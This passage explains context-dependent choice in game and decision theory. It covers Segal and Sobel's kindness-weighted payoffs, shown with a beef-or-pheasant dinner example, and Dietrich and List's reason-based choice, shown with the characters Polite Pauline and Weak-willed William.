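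The formula also limits which equilibria a game can have. Suppose each of two players has two strategies, and a profile is an equilibrium whenever one player tosses a fair coin between their strategies and the other plays either strategy for certain. Each player's two strategies are then both best replies to the other's coin toss, so by independence a mixture of them is too. Both players tossing coins must therefore also be an equilibrium.

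Some ordinary shortcuts still fail. In another example, one person brings beef or pheasant to a dinner and the other brings red or white wine. The cook's payoff comes first:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| **Beef** | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| **Pheasant** | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

The cook personally prefers pheasant with either wine. But suppose the cook is grateful for red wine and puts a weight of 1 on the guest's payoff. Beef is then worth 15 + 30 = 45 and pheasant 20 + 20 = 40, so the cook brings beef. If the guest brings white wine, the cook resents it and uses a weight of −1/2. Beef is then worth 9 − 5 = 4 and pheasant 10 − 10 = 0, so the cook brings beef again, this time to lower the guest's payoff.

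In standard game theory, beef would now be the best reply to any mixture of the two wines, because a dish's value against a mixture is the average of its values against each wine. Here, though, the cook may feel neither grateful nor resentful towards a guest who tosses a coin to choose the wine. The weight is then 0, which makes pheasant worth 15 and beef 12, so the cook brings pheasant. We therefore have to check mixtures separately to find the cook's best replies.

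Segal and Sobel regain another simplification by assuming it. One of their axioms requires that duplicating a strategy never change how a player ranks the others. This limits how players can judge each other's kindness. A player can judge it by the best or worst payoff that the other person makes available, but using the average would violate the axiom. If someone leaves you a choice between 0 and 10, the average is 5. Adding a second strategy that yields 10 would raise the average to 6.7 without making the other person any kinder.

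Under a further condition on how players respond to kindness, Segal and Sobel show that a player puts more weight on the other person's payoff when that person behaves more nicely, as long as the player's choices determine the weight exactly. When a player has only two strategies, their choices often don't determine it exactly. For example, a responder who rejects an 8–2 split reveals only that the weight is at most −1/4, so it could be −0.3 or −3.

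### Choosing by a short list of properties

Segal and Sobel's formula covers people who respond to kindness, but not someone who wants to back a winner or avoid early flights. Dietrich and List (2016) propose a more general restriction in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They describe each option by its properties in a particular choice situation and assume that only some properties matter to the agent. The agent ranks bundles of the properties that matter and accepts the options whose bundles rank highest.

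Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being a big fruit. Others relate it to the situation, such as being the last apple in the basket, and some belong to the situation alone, such as the presence of chocolate. Dietrich and List's character Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Her ranking has six places:

big and polite > medium and polite > small and polite > big > medium > small.

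If a basket contains two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. If someone removes an apple, neither fruit is polite to take, so she takes the banana.

No ranking of fruits could explain this, but Pauline's choices are still easy to study. Suppose there are two apples, two bananas and two oranges of each size. These 18 fruits can form 262,143 baskets. Pauline's choice depends only on which of the six bundles are available, so there are at most 2⁶ − 1 = 63 cases to consider. Her ranking of the bundles also predicts what she will do with a fruit she has never seen, whereas an unrestricted rule would allow her to do anything.

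Dietrich and List prove exactly which choices their theory can explain for a given list of properties. It uses versions of three conditions that have already appeared here:

- *Equal treatment*: in any one situation, the agent accepts both or neither of two options with the same properties. This is closedness with properties in place of outcomes.
- *Same bundles*: if two situations offer the same bundles of properties, the agent accepts the same bundles in both. This corresponds to context-independence.
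- *Coherence*: the agent must accept an available bundle if, for every available bundle, there is some situation where it accepted the first while the other was on offer. This is a variant of a condition from Richter.

Choices have an explanation of this kind exactly when they satisfy equal treatment and coherence. Coherence already implies the condition about the same bundles.

For the judge who wants to back the winner, we can use a single property, "my vote matches the winner". A vote either has this property or lacks it, so there are three possible rankings. A judge who prefers a match follows the fixed-point rule and accepts every vote when none matches. A judge who prefers a mismatch is a punk, and a judge who is indifferent between the two accepts every vote in every context. With three candidates, this property reduces the 6.6 × 10²² total rules to three, two of which are process-sensitive.

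The theory also covers people who care about different things in different situations. Weak-willed William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then he considers only size. Dietrich and List require any such change to depend on an identifiable property of the situation, so that economists can't invent one whenever a prediction fails. If the presence of chocolate is the only such property, William must care about the same things when choosing from any two baskets without chocolate.

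These limits depend on the list of properties. If the list includes "being this particular option in this particular situation", the theory can explain any choices, just as maximisation can when an outcome includes the whole context. Dietrich and List reply that every scientific theory needs auxiliary assumptions. When Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's predictions, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan.

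That defence shows that relying on a list isn't a fault peculiar to Dietrich and List's theory, but it doesn't establish which properties belong on the list. They suggest preferring explanations that use few properties, and using evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. If Pauline tells us she didn't want to take the last apple, we have a reason to include politeness that doesn't come from the choice we are trying to explain. We can then test the explanation by adding another apple to the basket.
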